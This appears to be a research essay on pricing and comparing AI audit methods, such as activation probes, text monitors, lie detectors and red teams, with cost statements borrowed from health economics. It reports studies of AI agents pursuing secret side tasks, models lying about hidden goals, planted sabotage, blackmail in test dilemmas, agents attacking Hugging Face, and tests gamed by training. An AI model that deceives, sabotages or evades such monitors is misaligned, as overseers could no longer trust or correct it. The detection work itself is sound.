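*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from FAR.AI, compared the two approaches on a larger scale. AI agents carried out ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs they also pursued a secret side task. The study tested probes that read the agents' activations against AI monitors that read only what the agents did. On the two sets of tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and the best text monitors had 0.977 and 0.976.

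A small difference in AUROC can hide a larger one in practice, because AUROC covers every possible alarm threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be useful. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the best probe on one large model flagged a higher share of the steps after a side task had begun than a strong text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Performance at a low false alarm rate matters to auditors because checking false alarms can cost more than running the detector.

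The probes also took far less compute to run, since they read activations the model had already computed. But Hollinsworth and colleagues first had to assemble 163,016 labelled transcripts. They have published these, so later auditors can avoid much of that initial work. Outside auditors must still get access to a model's activations, while a developer that already has them can run the probes immediately.

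Some lies can't be detected from the text alone. In one test, two models gave the same denial that they had a particular hidden goal, and only one was telling the truth. A detector that saw only the replies would have had to guess, but a white-box probe separated the models with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, however, grey-box access could have replaced white-box access. When each model was asked whether it had answered truthfully, the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" did about as well as the main probe, with median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908.

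*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reported much worse results. The researchers tested detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to keep a secret. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. An AI judge that read the models' private reasoning scored 0.82. The comparison favors the judge, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

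Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same models and did well on most of them. Their scores aren't directly comparable, because they used a different measure and kept only answers where the reasoning agreed with the label. But their training data came from 28 sources, and this variety probably helped. The probes they tested on the agents' side tasks kept improving as they added more of the data. When Goyal and colleagues added more examples of a single kind of lie, their probes got slightly worse at recognising other kinds. An auditor who hopes to make up for limited access with more data should look for new kinds of examples before collecting more of the same.

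### A price or a condition

There is a good case for converting access into money, because a comparison that omits access treats it as free. Suppose a white-box method costs the auditor $5,000 and a black-box method with the same detection rate costs $20,000. If the white-box method also requires $50,000 of the developer's staff time, it costs society more. Staff hours, travel, secure rooms and security specialists all have ordinary prices, so a comparison should include them.

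Goyal and colleagues' curves can also help put a dollar value on access. If a labelled transcript costs $5 (an invented figure), the 2,900 extra transcripts in the lie experiment would cost $14,500 and still not quite replace access to one hidden layer. For an auditor who would otherwise buy those transcripts, access to the layer is worth more than that.

That is the benefit to the auditor, but the developer's cost could be quite different. It is hard to estimate, mainly because of the risk of a leak. If a leak would do $200 million of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected cost is $20,000 per audit. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $200,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 similar audits without a leak to show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, and nobody has run that many. The developer is best placed to make the estimate, but a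 developer that wants to refuse access benefits from a high one.

Some access also can't be replaced by spending more. In the manipulation task, an auditor with only outputs did no better than chance with any amount of data or computing that Goyal and colleagues tried. An auditor without the legal power to demand access to a model's internals may also be unable to buy it. A regulator choosing a method needs to know whether auditors can use it at all, which a dollar total doesn't show.

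It is better to include the measurable costs of access in the monetary total and report the access itself as a separate condition. The risk of a leak belongs with that condition, along with a range of estimates if the developer will provide one. If the risk were counted in the total, a guess about a rare event could decide which method looks cheapest.

The access condition should list what the auditor could see and do, because the usual labels, such as "black-box", are too coarse. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's raw reasoning as black-box, but in experiments by Cooney and colleagues, the judge that read this reasoning was the only detector that still worked well on trained lies.

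## What a published cost statement should contain

A cost statement is a short table, published with an audit's findings, that lists what the audit used and who supplied it. It should include enough detail for readers who disagree with the auditor's prices or assumptions to calculate their own total. This requires at least the following eight items.

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
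| Question | The question or standard, the exact version of the target, and what changes would make the answer out of date | Costs are comparable only for audits of similar questions |
| Whose costs | Which parties' costs the total includes | One audit can have several correct totals |
| Queries and tokens | Queries, distinct prompts, and fresh input, cached input and output tokens, for each model version | Readers can apply their own prices |
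| Computing | Dollars at list price on a stated date, rented processor hours, and who paid | Donated credits would otherwise look free |
| People's time | Active hours by task and skill, for the auditor and the developer, with start and end dates | Testing may be a small part of the work |
| Access | What the auditor asked for, and what the developer granted, refused or delayed | Some methods are impossible without it |
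| Fixed and marginal cost | Set-up cost, the cost of one more audit, and how many audits will share the set-up | A first audit can cost far more than a later one |
| Results | Distinct confirmed findings by seriousness, false alarms, and failed or abandoned attempts | Successes alone make a method look cheap |

A cost statement should include refused access and failed attempts, which auditors can easily forget to report. If a developer refuses access to a model's activations, the auditor may spend weeks on a substitute, and without a record of the refusal the auditor looks slow. Suppose an auditor tries six ways of prompting a model, at 1,000 queries each, and only the sixth works. Reporting 1,000 queries instead of 6,000 would mislead the next auditor, who may have to repeat the search on a different model.

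Each figure also needs a note on where it came from, such as a bill, a usage log, a timesheet or somebody's memory.

### What existing standards ask for

The audit card is the nearest thing to a cost statement. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a standard summary of an evaluation's context. Its checklist covers how much computing power the auditors had, how many people took part and for how long, which shortages limited the work, and how the auditors were paid, for example by the hour or with a fixed fee.

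These questions are mostly about the resources set aside for an audit, which can differ a lot from the resources the audit used. An auditor who received $1 million in credits and spent $50,000 could accurately answer the computing question with $1 million. The checklist also has no question about the developer's staff time or about false alarms.

Few evaluators published even this much. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models, released between October 2023 and February 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested but only 0.35 on access and resources. Seven reports included some information about resources, but none got full marks. Only three included any details about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, mostly about people hired to provide a human score for comparison.

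Practice may have improved since the survey came out in April 2025. One practical obstacle, an evaluator at an AI company told the researchers, is that resources, including time, are hard to measure in a chaotic situation.

Rules gave evaluators little reason to disclose access and resources. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the survey, two called for this disclosure: the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its code of practice, and the International AI Safety Report, which isn't binding.

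Guidance from 2026 puts more emphasis on resources. In May, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the playbook's list of things to disclose includes "the resources available", the system tested, its tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. A developer's support for this is encouraging because developers can usually block disclosure.

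In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) makes cost control one of three principles for designing a test. It advises evaluators to choose a number of questions and repeats that balances statistical power against the budget, but it leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. It also tells evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. These notes would supply much of the record of failed attempts. The guidance doesn't cover red teaming or tests of AI agents, which include some of the most expensive audits.

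*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), has useful wording for the first item in the statement. It asks evaluators to specify why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it examines and which contexts its results apply to.

Some evaluators already describe their access well. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it sorted the private evidence into internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic risk report and explained in an appendix how it had carried out the review. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gives the dates of the assessment and says whether the companies removed anything important to the conclusions.

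### Rules from health economics

Health economists have long had to compare studies that count costs differently. Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, set out a 28-item checklist for reporting what a treatment costs and achieves. Several of its rules would work for audits with almost no change:

- Authors state whose perspective they took, and why. For an audit, this could be the auditor's, the developer's or society's.
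- They give the dates of both the quantities and the prices, and the currency.
- They report how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result.
- They say who funded the study and what part the funder played in it.
- They say whether they wrote an analysis plan. An auditor with a plan would find it harder to lower the standard for a finding after a disappointing week.

CHEERS also has a sensible rule that authors write "Not applicable" where an item is irrelevant and "Not reported" where the information is missing. Without these labels, an empty cell could mean either that an audit used no rented processors or that nobody kept the bill.

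Two studies can follow the checklist fully and still report totals that can't be compared, because authors have to explain their choices but are free to make different ones. Health economists address this with a reference case, a common set of assumptions under which every study reports one result, alongside any other results its authors prefer.

A reference case for audits could require auditors to report the cost to society, with computing priced at list price, all hours counted from the first meeting to publication, and standard hourly rates used for each role. For the hiring audit in the first section, the reference figure would be the $28,500 cost to society, although the auditor and the developer could still publish their own totals. Standard rates would remove differences that have nothing to do with the method. If one auditor pays specialists $200 an hour and another pays $60, the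 same 100 hours cost $20,000 at the first firm and $6,000 at the second. A client choosing between the two firms would still want to know their actual rates.

A structured table of costs and benefits is also useful. Husereau and colleagues note that an expert panel on cost-effectiveness in medicine recommended one. The hiring audit's table, with columns for the auditor, the developer and society, is a simple version of the cost part of such a table.

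Some methods from health economics don't work well for AI audits. Discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that arrive years later, hardly matters for an audit that takes six weeks. More seriously, auditors have no common unit for benefits like the one many health studies use, which combines length and quality of life. They can't measure a biased hiring model and a jailbreak for chemical weapons on the same scale, so a cost statement has to list findings by type and seriousness.

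The time horizon is normally the period a study covers, but for an audit it should be how long the answer stays valid. A $50,000 audit that a model update makes obsolete after a month is poorer value than one that holds for a year. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined explicitly stated what would make its results out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

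Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage using the checklist to score studies, because nobody has validated a scoring system for it. They also limit its use in reviews to judging how well authors reported a study, not how well they conducted it. A cost statement would have the same limit, since an auditor could fill in every line after investigating the wrong question.

The history of CHEERS also suggests that a voluntary form would have limited effect. The first version appeared in 2013, and nine years later its successor still found "a considerable lack of standardisation and transparency" in the field. Most auditors would probably publish cost statements only if their clients or regulators insisted on them.

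### A statement for METR's Hugging Face inquiry

METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is a good test of the form, because METR described its process in unusual detail. In the table, "not reported" means METR's account of its process doesn't include the information, and "redacted" means OpenAI removed it.

| Item | Public information | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July 2026, one of them added at OpenAI's request | – |
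| Whose costs | Computing supplied by OpenAI; METR charged no fee | Total for METR, OpenAI or society: not reported |
| Queries and tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and GPT-5.6 Terra sorted messages by project | Queries and tokens: not reported. Some figures about the transcripts: redacted |
| Computing | About $400,000 in API credits, by METR's estimate | Date of prices and split by task: not reported |
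| Auditors' time | Three people on site over six days; 28 days from agreement to publication | Hours by task, and all hours off site: not reported |
| Developer's time | Nine researchers spoke to METR in some depth; others may have helped | Hours: not reported |
| Access granted | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, 1.2 million message-board entries, and Sol without its hacking safeguards | – |
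| Access refused or unavailable | The main model in the attack, direct access to OpenAI's data systems, and exact times for most of the agents' actions | – |
| Access delayed | METR proposed a wider set of data on 3 August and got a narrower version of it on 15 August | – |
| Fixed and marginal cost | METR built tools for reading transcripts during the first visit | Cost of the tools, and of a further inquiry: not reported |
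| Findings | Preliminary answers to all seven questions | – |
| False alarms | In one search, 4 to 7 of the 10 results were wrong | Total for all searches: not reported |
| Failed attempts | METR made little use of the final results of three searches | Complete list: not reported |

The lines on access are the most complete, partly because OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general. OpenAI kept the right to redact any other non-public information. An auditor who wants to publish a cost statement should get a similar agreement before starting, when it is easier to turn down the work.

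The statement should also give the reasons for any refusal. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. It also said that it didn't have enough time or computing to reconstruct the exact times, though it did retrieve them for 20 actions so that METR could check its estimates. Reporting only that OpenAI refused would have made it look less cooperative than it was.

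METR could probably have filled several of the gaps with little effort. A usage log would give the token count, and a timesheet would give the hours. Off-site hours matter because much of the writing was done off site. METR sent OpenAI its first draft on 1 August, then revised the report through four rounds of comments before publishing it on 26 August. The six days on site are therefore a poor measure of how long such an inquiry takes.

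The list of failed attempts would be harder to complete afterwards. METR's account of its first visit describes several searches for particular behaviour and mentions others that the investigators "no longer recall".

Only OpenAI could supply its staff hours, and it would first have to decide which ones to count. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also ran its own investigation, with help from outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI's staff would have collected some of the same data without METR. A fair statement would count the extra hours that METR's requests caused and list the shared work separately. Counting OpenAI's whole investigation would greatly overstate the cost of METR's inquiry, but readers need to see the shared work to know what METR would have needed if OpenAI hadn't already been investigating.

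### Objections to publishing costs

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that small auditors may not have. A cost statement that takes ten hours to prepare adds 2.5% to a 400-hour audit but 25% to a 40-hour one. A short form would help, with total tokens from the provider's bill, hours rounded to the nearest ten, and "not reported" for anything the auditor didn't track. Recording hours and tokens during the work also takes much less effort than reconstructing them later.

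Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pool money for outside assessments. Such a fund could also pay for preparing cost statements and make publishing them a condition of its grants.

Some cost figures are commercially sensitive. An auditor may not want rivals to see its staffing, and a developer may worry that token counts reveal how its model works. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it redacted figures about the length of METR's transcripts. Publishing a range often protects the secret and still gives readers a useful figure. If one audit cost between $10,000 and $20,000 and another cost between $100,000 and $200,000, readers know that the second audit cost 5 to 20 times as much. But if both fall in the same range, readers can't tell which was cheaper.

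If even a range would reveal too much, the auditor could file the exact figures with a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audit reports, in which the public sees a redacted version and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators see the full text. The EU came close to asking for such filings. Staufer and colleagues report that the third draft of its code of practice would have had developers tell the EU's AI Office what resources they used to evaluate their models.

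The regulator could then publish averages if enough auditors had filed. If only two had filed, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

Confidential filing would also help detect false figures. An auditor might understate its hours to look efficient or overstate them to look thorough. The public could not tell, but a regulator could ask for the bills and timesheets behind a sample of statements.

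Another worry is that developers can learn from published budgets how hard their models will be tested. If an auditor's statements show that it always spends 40 hours trying to break a model's safeguards, a developer could improve the safeguards until its own testers need 50 hours, and then stop. The model would be safer than before, but it would almost certainly pass the audit, and the pass would be little evidence that it could withstand an attacker with 200 hours to spend.

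Publishing the statement only after the audit partly solves this problem, but the developer could still use old statements to predict the next budget. To make this harder, the auditor could vary the hours at random, perhaps between 20 and 100, or publish a total without breaking it down by risk. Delaying publication by several months would also help, and a record of tokens and hours would lose less of its usefulness in that time than one that gave only dollars.

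For many audits, though, keeping the number of queries secret would achieve little, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can count them. METR, for example, had to ask OpenAI to raise its rate limits. Publishing the number would mainly inform other developers that expect to face the same auditor.

Finally, a public record of refusals might make developers less willing to let auditors in at all. METR says it was aware during the Hugging Face inquiry that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor could reduce this risk by using the same form for every company and printing the developer's explanation beside each refusal.

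## Comparing methods by what they detect for the money

Suppose a regulator knows that a model has one serious flaw but doesn't know what it is, and can pay for any of three methods of finding it. An automated black-box sweep sends the model thousands of prepared prompts and flags suspicious answers. A human red team attacks the model by hand. A white-box audit also examines the model's internals. All figures for this example are invented.

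| Method | Cost | Detection rate | Average cost per expected detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sweep | $20,000 | 0.40 | $50,000 |
| Human red team | $120,000 | 0.60 | $200,000 |
| White-box audit | $200,000 | 0.80 | $250,000 |

The average cost per expected detection is the cost divided by the detection rate. On this measure the sweep is five times better value than the white-box audit. But the sweep misses the flaw 60% of the time, and the average doesn't show what it would cost to do better. The incremental cost does:

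incremental cost = extra cost / extra detection rate

*Should Scotland provide genome-wide sequencing for the diagnosis of rare developmental disorders?* uses the same formula to compare each genetic test with the next-best alternative.

Moving from the sweep to the red team costs $100,000 more and adds 0.20 to the detection rate, or $500,000 per extra detection. Moving from the sweep to the white-box audit costs $180,000 more and adds 0.40, or $450,000 per extra detection. The red team can therefore be excluded from the comparison. A regulator with many such models could give half of them a sweep and the other half a white-box audit, which would match the red team's detection rate of 0.60 at an average of $110,000 per model, $10,000 less than the red team. Health economists call this extended dominance, and *Cost-effectiveness in diagnosis of stable angina patients* eliminates such options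 before calculating any incremental costs.

The choice between the other two depends on how much a missed flaw would cost:

expected total cost = cost of audit + (1 − detection rate) × loss from a missed flaw

If the loss is $450,000, the sweep and the white-box audit both come to $290,000, and the red team to $300,000. The white-box audit is cheapest for any larger loss. The sweep is cheapest for losses between $50,000 and $450,000, and no audit is worth paying for if the loss is below $50,000. This assumes that finding the flaw prevents the whole loss, which is true only if the developer fixes it.

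Medicine has rough conventions for how much to pay for a gain in health. For example, *Cost-effectiveness simulation and analysis of colorectal cancer screening* sets a ceiling of $50,000 per unit and picks the most effective option whose incremental cost stays below it. AI auditors have no agreed ceiling, so a regulator has to estimate the loss from each kind of flaw.

### Sharing the set-up cost

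If $150,000 of the white-box cost is fixed and the tools can be used for ten audits, each audit costs $15,000 + $50,000 = $65,000, and the incremental cost over the sweep falls from $450,000 to $112,500. The red team then costs nearly twice as much as the white-box audit and detects less.

A regulator can also work out how many audits must share the set-up cost for a method to break even with another. If a missed flaw costs $200,000, the white-box audit breaks even with the sweep at three audits. Those audits have to be similar enough to use the same tools, and detectors trained on one kind of lie, for instance, often fail on another. The other two methods may also have set-up costs, and spreading only one method's over several audits would make that method look better than it is.

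*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with both a one-time cost and a cost per audit. A relay resells access to other companies' models, and a dishonest one can secretly substitute a cheaper model. The test repeatedly asks for simple choices, such as a letter or a colour, and compares the pattern of answers with the genuine model's. Recording the genuine model's pattern takes 5,000 queries, and each audit takes 250. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the recording costs $0.96 and each audit costs about $0.05.

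The study also varied the number of queries, so we can calculate the cost of improving accuracy. For the Chinese model GLM-5.3, increasing the queries from 50 to 250 raised the share of correct verdicts from 91.5% to over 99.5%. The extra 200 queries cost about 1.1 cents per verdict, or roughly 14 cents per additional correct verdict.

### False alarms

The cost of each method should include checking its false alarms. If each false alarm costs $500 to check, and the sweep raises 40 while the white-box audit raises 10, the sweep's cost rises to $40,000 and the audit's to $70,000. The incremental cost of the white-box audit falls again, from $112,500 to $75,000.

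A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested scanners that look for malicious code in AI model files. One of them, ModelAudit, caught all 70 families of malicious files but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families, so it did only slightly better than a scanner that flags every file.

A combined score can hide the same problem. In the relay study, 15 of the 16 cases behind each score were substitutions, so a test that always reported a substitution would have been right 94% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the actual test on GLM-5.3 with 50 queries. The actual test also raised alarms about genuine models when the relay had changed their settings. For one DeepSeek model, instructions such as answering in lower case set off the alarm in at least 99% of audits. An auditor might want to know about such changes, but they don't prove that the relay swapped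 the model.

The best method can depend on how many false alarms the auditor will accept. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied customers who fine-tune a developer's model (train it further on their own data) to remove its safeguards. An AI agent examined each fine-tuned model and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each one 20 times with each set of tools.

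| What the agent had | Attacks detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The full set of tools has the highest detection rate when 1% false alarms are allowed, but falls far behind the second set when none are. Each set was tested on only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. One harmless model with a high score cut the full set's detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%, because avoiding that false alarm meant raising the threshold above the scores of most real attacks. Anyone using this table to choose tools would want many more harmless models in the test.

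Egler and colleagues also pooled audits. A supervising agent read ten separate reports, each from an agent with only the training data and queries, and could investigate further before giving its own score. This raised detection from 20.3% to 50.7% at a 1% false alarm rate. Each of the ten audits cost about $1 in computing, so pooling costs about $30 per extra detection, excluding the supervisor's own work. At a 5% false alarm rate, a single audit detects more than it does at 1%, so pooling adds less and the figure rises to $58. Pooling is therefore most valuable to a developer that needs to avoid blocking honest customers.

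### How common the flaw is

So far the regulator has known that the flaw is there. If only a share p of models have it, most audits have nothing to find, and

cost per extra detection = extra cost / (p × extra detection rate)

If one model in ten has the flaw, the white-box audit's incremental cost rises from $112,500 to $1,125,000, not counting false alarms. Medical studies make the same adjustment. *Should patients with abnormal liver function tests in primary care be tested*, a study of testing for viral hepatitis, multiplies each test's detection rate by the share of patients who have the disease.

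If 1 in 1,000 fine-tunes is malicious, pooling costs about $30,000 per extra detection instead of $30. Rarity also makes false alarms matter more, because every 1,000 fine-tunes would produce about ten false alarms and, on average, half a real detection.

An auditor with many similar targets has to decide how many to examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes spot checks on whether people still understand research that AI has done. If 25% of projects would fail a check, 17 randomly chosen checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 checks. These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who recognised only 60% would need 29 checks instead of 17. For rare failures, the proposal relies on warning signs, such as a lack of human review, to choose which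 projects to check. This saves money if the signs do predict failures, but the auditor still needs some random checks to find failures that show no warning signs.

### Combining methods

A method that looks like poor value alone can be worth using alongside another. At the original one-off prices, the sweep and the red team together cost $140,000. If they miss the flaw independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the pair's detection rate is 0.76. If the red team finds everything the sweep would have found, the pair's rate is only 0.60, and the sweep is a waste of money. The pair is better value than a mixture of sweeps and white-box audits if its rate is above about 0.67. Whether the red team is worth hiring therefore depends on how much the two methods' findings overlap, which can't be worked out from their separate detection rates.

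The order matters as well. With the white-box set-up shared between ten audits, the regulator could run the sweep first and do the white-box audit only if the sweep finds nothing. The average cost is

$20,000 + $15,000 + 0.6 × $50,000 = $65,000

Using the sweep with the white-box audit costs the same as the white-box audit alone, because the sweep saves as much as it costs. The combined detection rate is at least 0.80, and it is 0.88 if the methods miss flaws independently.

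The saving depends on there being only one flaw. When the number of flaws is unknown, finding one is a poor reason to stop. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, four of the five auditors of one experiment fully identified a major planted flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws.

Repeating a cheap method is less useful than it looks if it has blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adapts a formula from reliability engineering for auditors that share components, such as the same underlying model:

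chance that a flaw escapes k audits = γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Here γ is the share of flaws that such auditors always miss, and q is the chance that one audit misses any other flaw. Suppose the sweep always misses half of all flaws and has a 20% chance of missing each of the others. One sweep then has a 0.40 chance of detecting a flaw, as in the example. Two sweeps have a 0.48 chance, rather than the 0.64 they would have if their misses were independent, and no number of sweeps can exceed 0.50. The second sweep costs $250,000 per extra detection, more than twice as much as switching to the shared white-box audit.

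The sabotage study suggests that human auditors share blind spots. On average, nearly five people had a chance to find each planted flaw, and each attempt at least partly identified the flaw 26% of the time. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find and the auditors' misses independent, the group would have caught about three-quarters of them, but it caught only about half. Some flaws were probably hard for everyone, so hiring more auditors with similar skills would have been a poor way to find them.

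Reviews by different AI models may complement one another better than repeated reviews by the same model. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one of Anthropic's Claude models. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the Claude model.

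*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five models to check 50 tasks in a scientific benchmark with 24 known faults. The best single model found 13 of the faults, and all five together found 20. The whole audit cost under $15 in computing, so the seven extra faults cost at most about $2 each. The researchers also sorted through 272 other findings from the models, some of them duplicates. Only 24 of these looked like strong candidates for real faults, and they fell into five clusters. At ten minutes per finding, the sorting would take a person about 45 hours and cost far more than the models did.

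Combining methods also combines their false alarms. *Beyond F1* added two more scanners to ModelAudit and flagged any file that at least one scanner flagged. The added scanners detected nothing new, since ModelAudit had already caught every malicious family, and the 60 false alarms remained. Requiring two scanners to agree would usually reduce false alarms but could miss real flaws.

### Seriousness and uncertainty

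Detection rates, like counts of findings, can hide how serious the flaws are. Suppose the flaw in the example is equally likely to be minor, costing $50,000 if missed, or serious, costing $2 million. The sweep catches 60% of minor flaws and 20% of serious ones, so its average detection rate is still 0.40. The white-box audit catches 80% of both.

| Flaw | Chance | Extra detection from white-box audit | Loss if missed | Extra loss prevented |
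|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.5 | 0.20 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Serious | 0.5 | 0.60 | $2,000,000 | $600,000 |

The white-box audit prevents $605,000 more loss on average and costs $45,000 more when the set-up cost is shared. Using only the average detection rates and the average loss would have given $410,000. Averages can also overstate the benefit of the more expensive method if the cheaper one is better at detecting serious flaws. In the sabotage study, human auditors fully identified 21% of major flaws and 13% of minor ones.

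Detection rates are also uncertain, and dividing by a small difference between two of them magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose researchers had tested each method on 20 models with a known flaw, and the sweep found 8 and the white-box audit 16. The difference in detection rates is 0.40, with a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.68. The shared white-box audit's incremental cost could then be anywhere from $66,000 to $366,000. If the red team had found 12, the interval for its difference from either method would include zero, where the incremental cost is undefined.

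The decision to drop the red team at the one-off prices is even more fragile. The red team would be worth considering again if its true detection rate were above 0.622 instead of 0.60. Twenty test models are too few to distinguish those rates, so a regulator should treat the decision as close.

It is often easier to compare the methods for a given loss:

net benefit = extra detection rate × loss − extra cost

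Net benefit is a sensible measure even when one method may be no better than the other. If a missed flaw costs $450,000 and white-box audits cost $65,000, the net benefit of replacing the sweep is $135,000, with a range of about $10,000 to $260,000. The white-box audit is the better choice across the whole range, although its incremental cost is very uncertain.

Uncertainty estimates also need to account for correlated results, such as those from repeated audits of one model. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of stand-alone or combined non-invasive imaging tests*, a study of heart scans, resampled its data to get intervals for incremental cost and accounted for patients coming from different countries. The sabotage researchers resampled both experiments and auditors, and their 95% interval for the human AUROC ran from 0.37 to 0.77, so the human auditors could have been anywhere from worse than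 guessing to fairly good.

### Where detection rates come from

Because detection rates come mostly from models with planted flaws, they depend heavily on how the researchers planted them.

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, shows how large the effect can be. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger kind of training. Across all the tools they tried, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model (documents with weaker training) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations with stronger training).

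The value of individual tools varied much more. On the easiest models, the best tool raised the success rate from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 86.6%. On the hardest, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. If the best tool for each group added $10 to the cost of an audit (an invented price), an extra detection would cost about $22 on the easiest models and at least $476 on the hardest. Nobody knows which models' flaws are most like real ones.

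A regulator couldn't put AuditBench's success rates straight into the formulas above. AuditBench can't supply a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent also had ten guesses in each run, and an auditor of a real product would have to investigate the wrong ones.

Planted flaws can be unrealistically easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents to believe false facts. Asking these models whether they had any surprising beliefs often exposed the planted fact, because of quirks in the documents. Accidental flaws don't come from documents written to create them, so the same question might never expose one. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that researchers can interpret, whereas real flaws may be more spread out.

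Detection rates also depend on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted racial, gender and age biases in models for clinical use and had an AI agent look for them. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Without access to internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily each model put its bias into words. A regulator worried about biases that models don't express should therefore expect a lower detection rate than the average. In the test, using a white-box tool took up two of the agent's limited number of turns. This discourages careless tool use, but two turns may be a poor estimate of what white-box access costs a developer.

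Developers can also test their own audits by planting flaws in a model. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. Catching such a model is a useful minimum standard, but one that hid its sabotage would probably be harder to catch.

A cautious regulator can try lower detection rates and see whether the decision changes. If both methods in the example detect real flaws at half the rate they detect planted ones, the shared white-box audit costs $225,000 per extra detection instead of $112,500. If only the white-box audit's rate halves, it detects no more than the sweep despite costing $45,000 more. Whether planted flaws favour one method therefore matters more to the comparison than whether they are easy in general.

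### When developers train to pass the test

A test's detection rate can fall after developers learn what the test looks like. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests that put a Claude model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal through bad behaviour such as blackmail. After they trained the model on tens of thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, bad behaviour on the test fell from 22% to about 1%. But the training didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, so the test became worse at revealing a problem that was still there.

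A better score on a known test can reflect a real improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model to give good advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own. This training did about as well on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The score on the original test alone couldn't have distinguished the two kinds of training, so an auditor needs a second test that the developer hasn't trained for.

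Suppose developers learn to pass the sweep in the example and its detection rate drops to 0.05. The sweep still costs $20,000, but its average cost per detection rises from $50,000 to $400,000. If the white-box audit still detects 0.80, its incremental cost per additional detection over the sweep falls from $112,500 to $60,000. A regulator still using the old detection rate would keep buying the sweep because it looked cheap.

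New prompts could restore some of the sweep's value. If writing them adds $5,000 to each audit and brings the detection rate back to 0.40, each extra detection costs about $14,000, far cheaper than switching methods. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri, its automated auditing tool, and made the tests more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them. Published scenarios can become training material, so the cost of writing new ones recurs. Changing the test also makes it harder to compare results from year to year, but an auditor can keep some questions the same and replace the rest each time.

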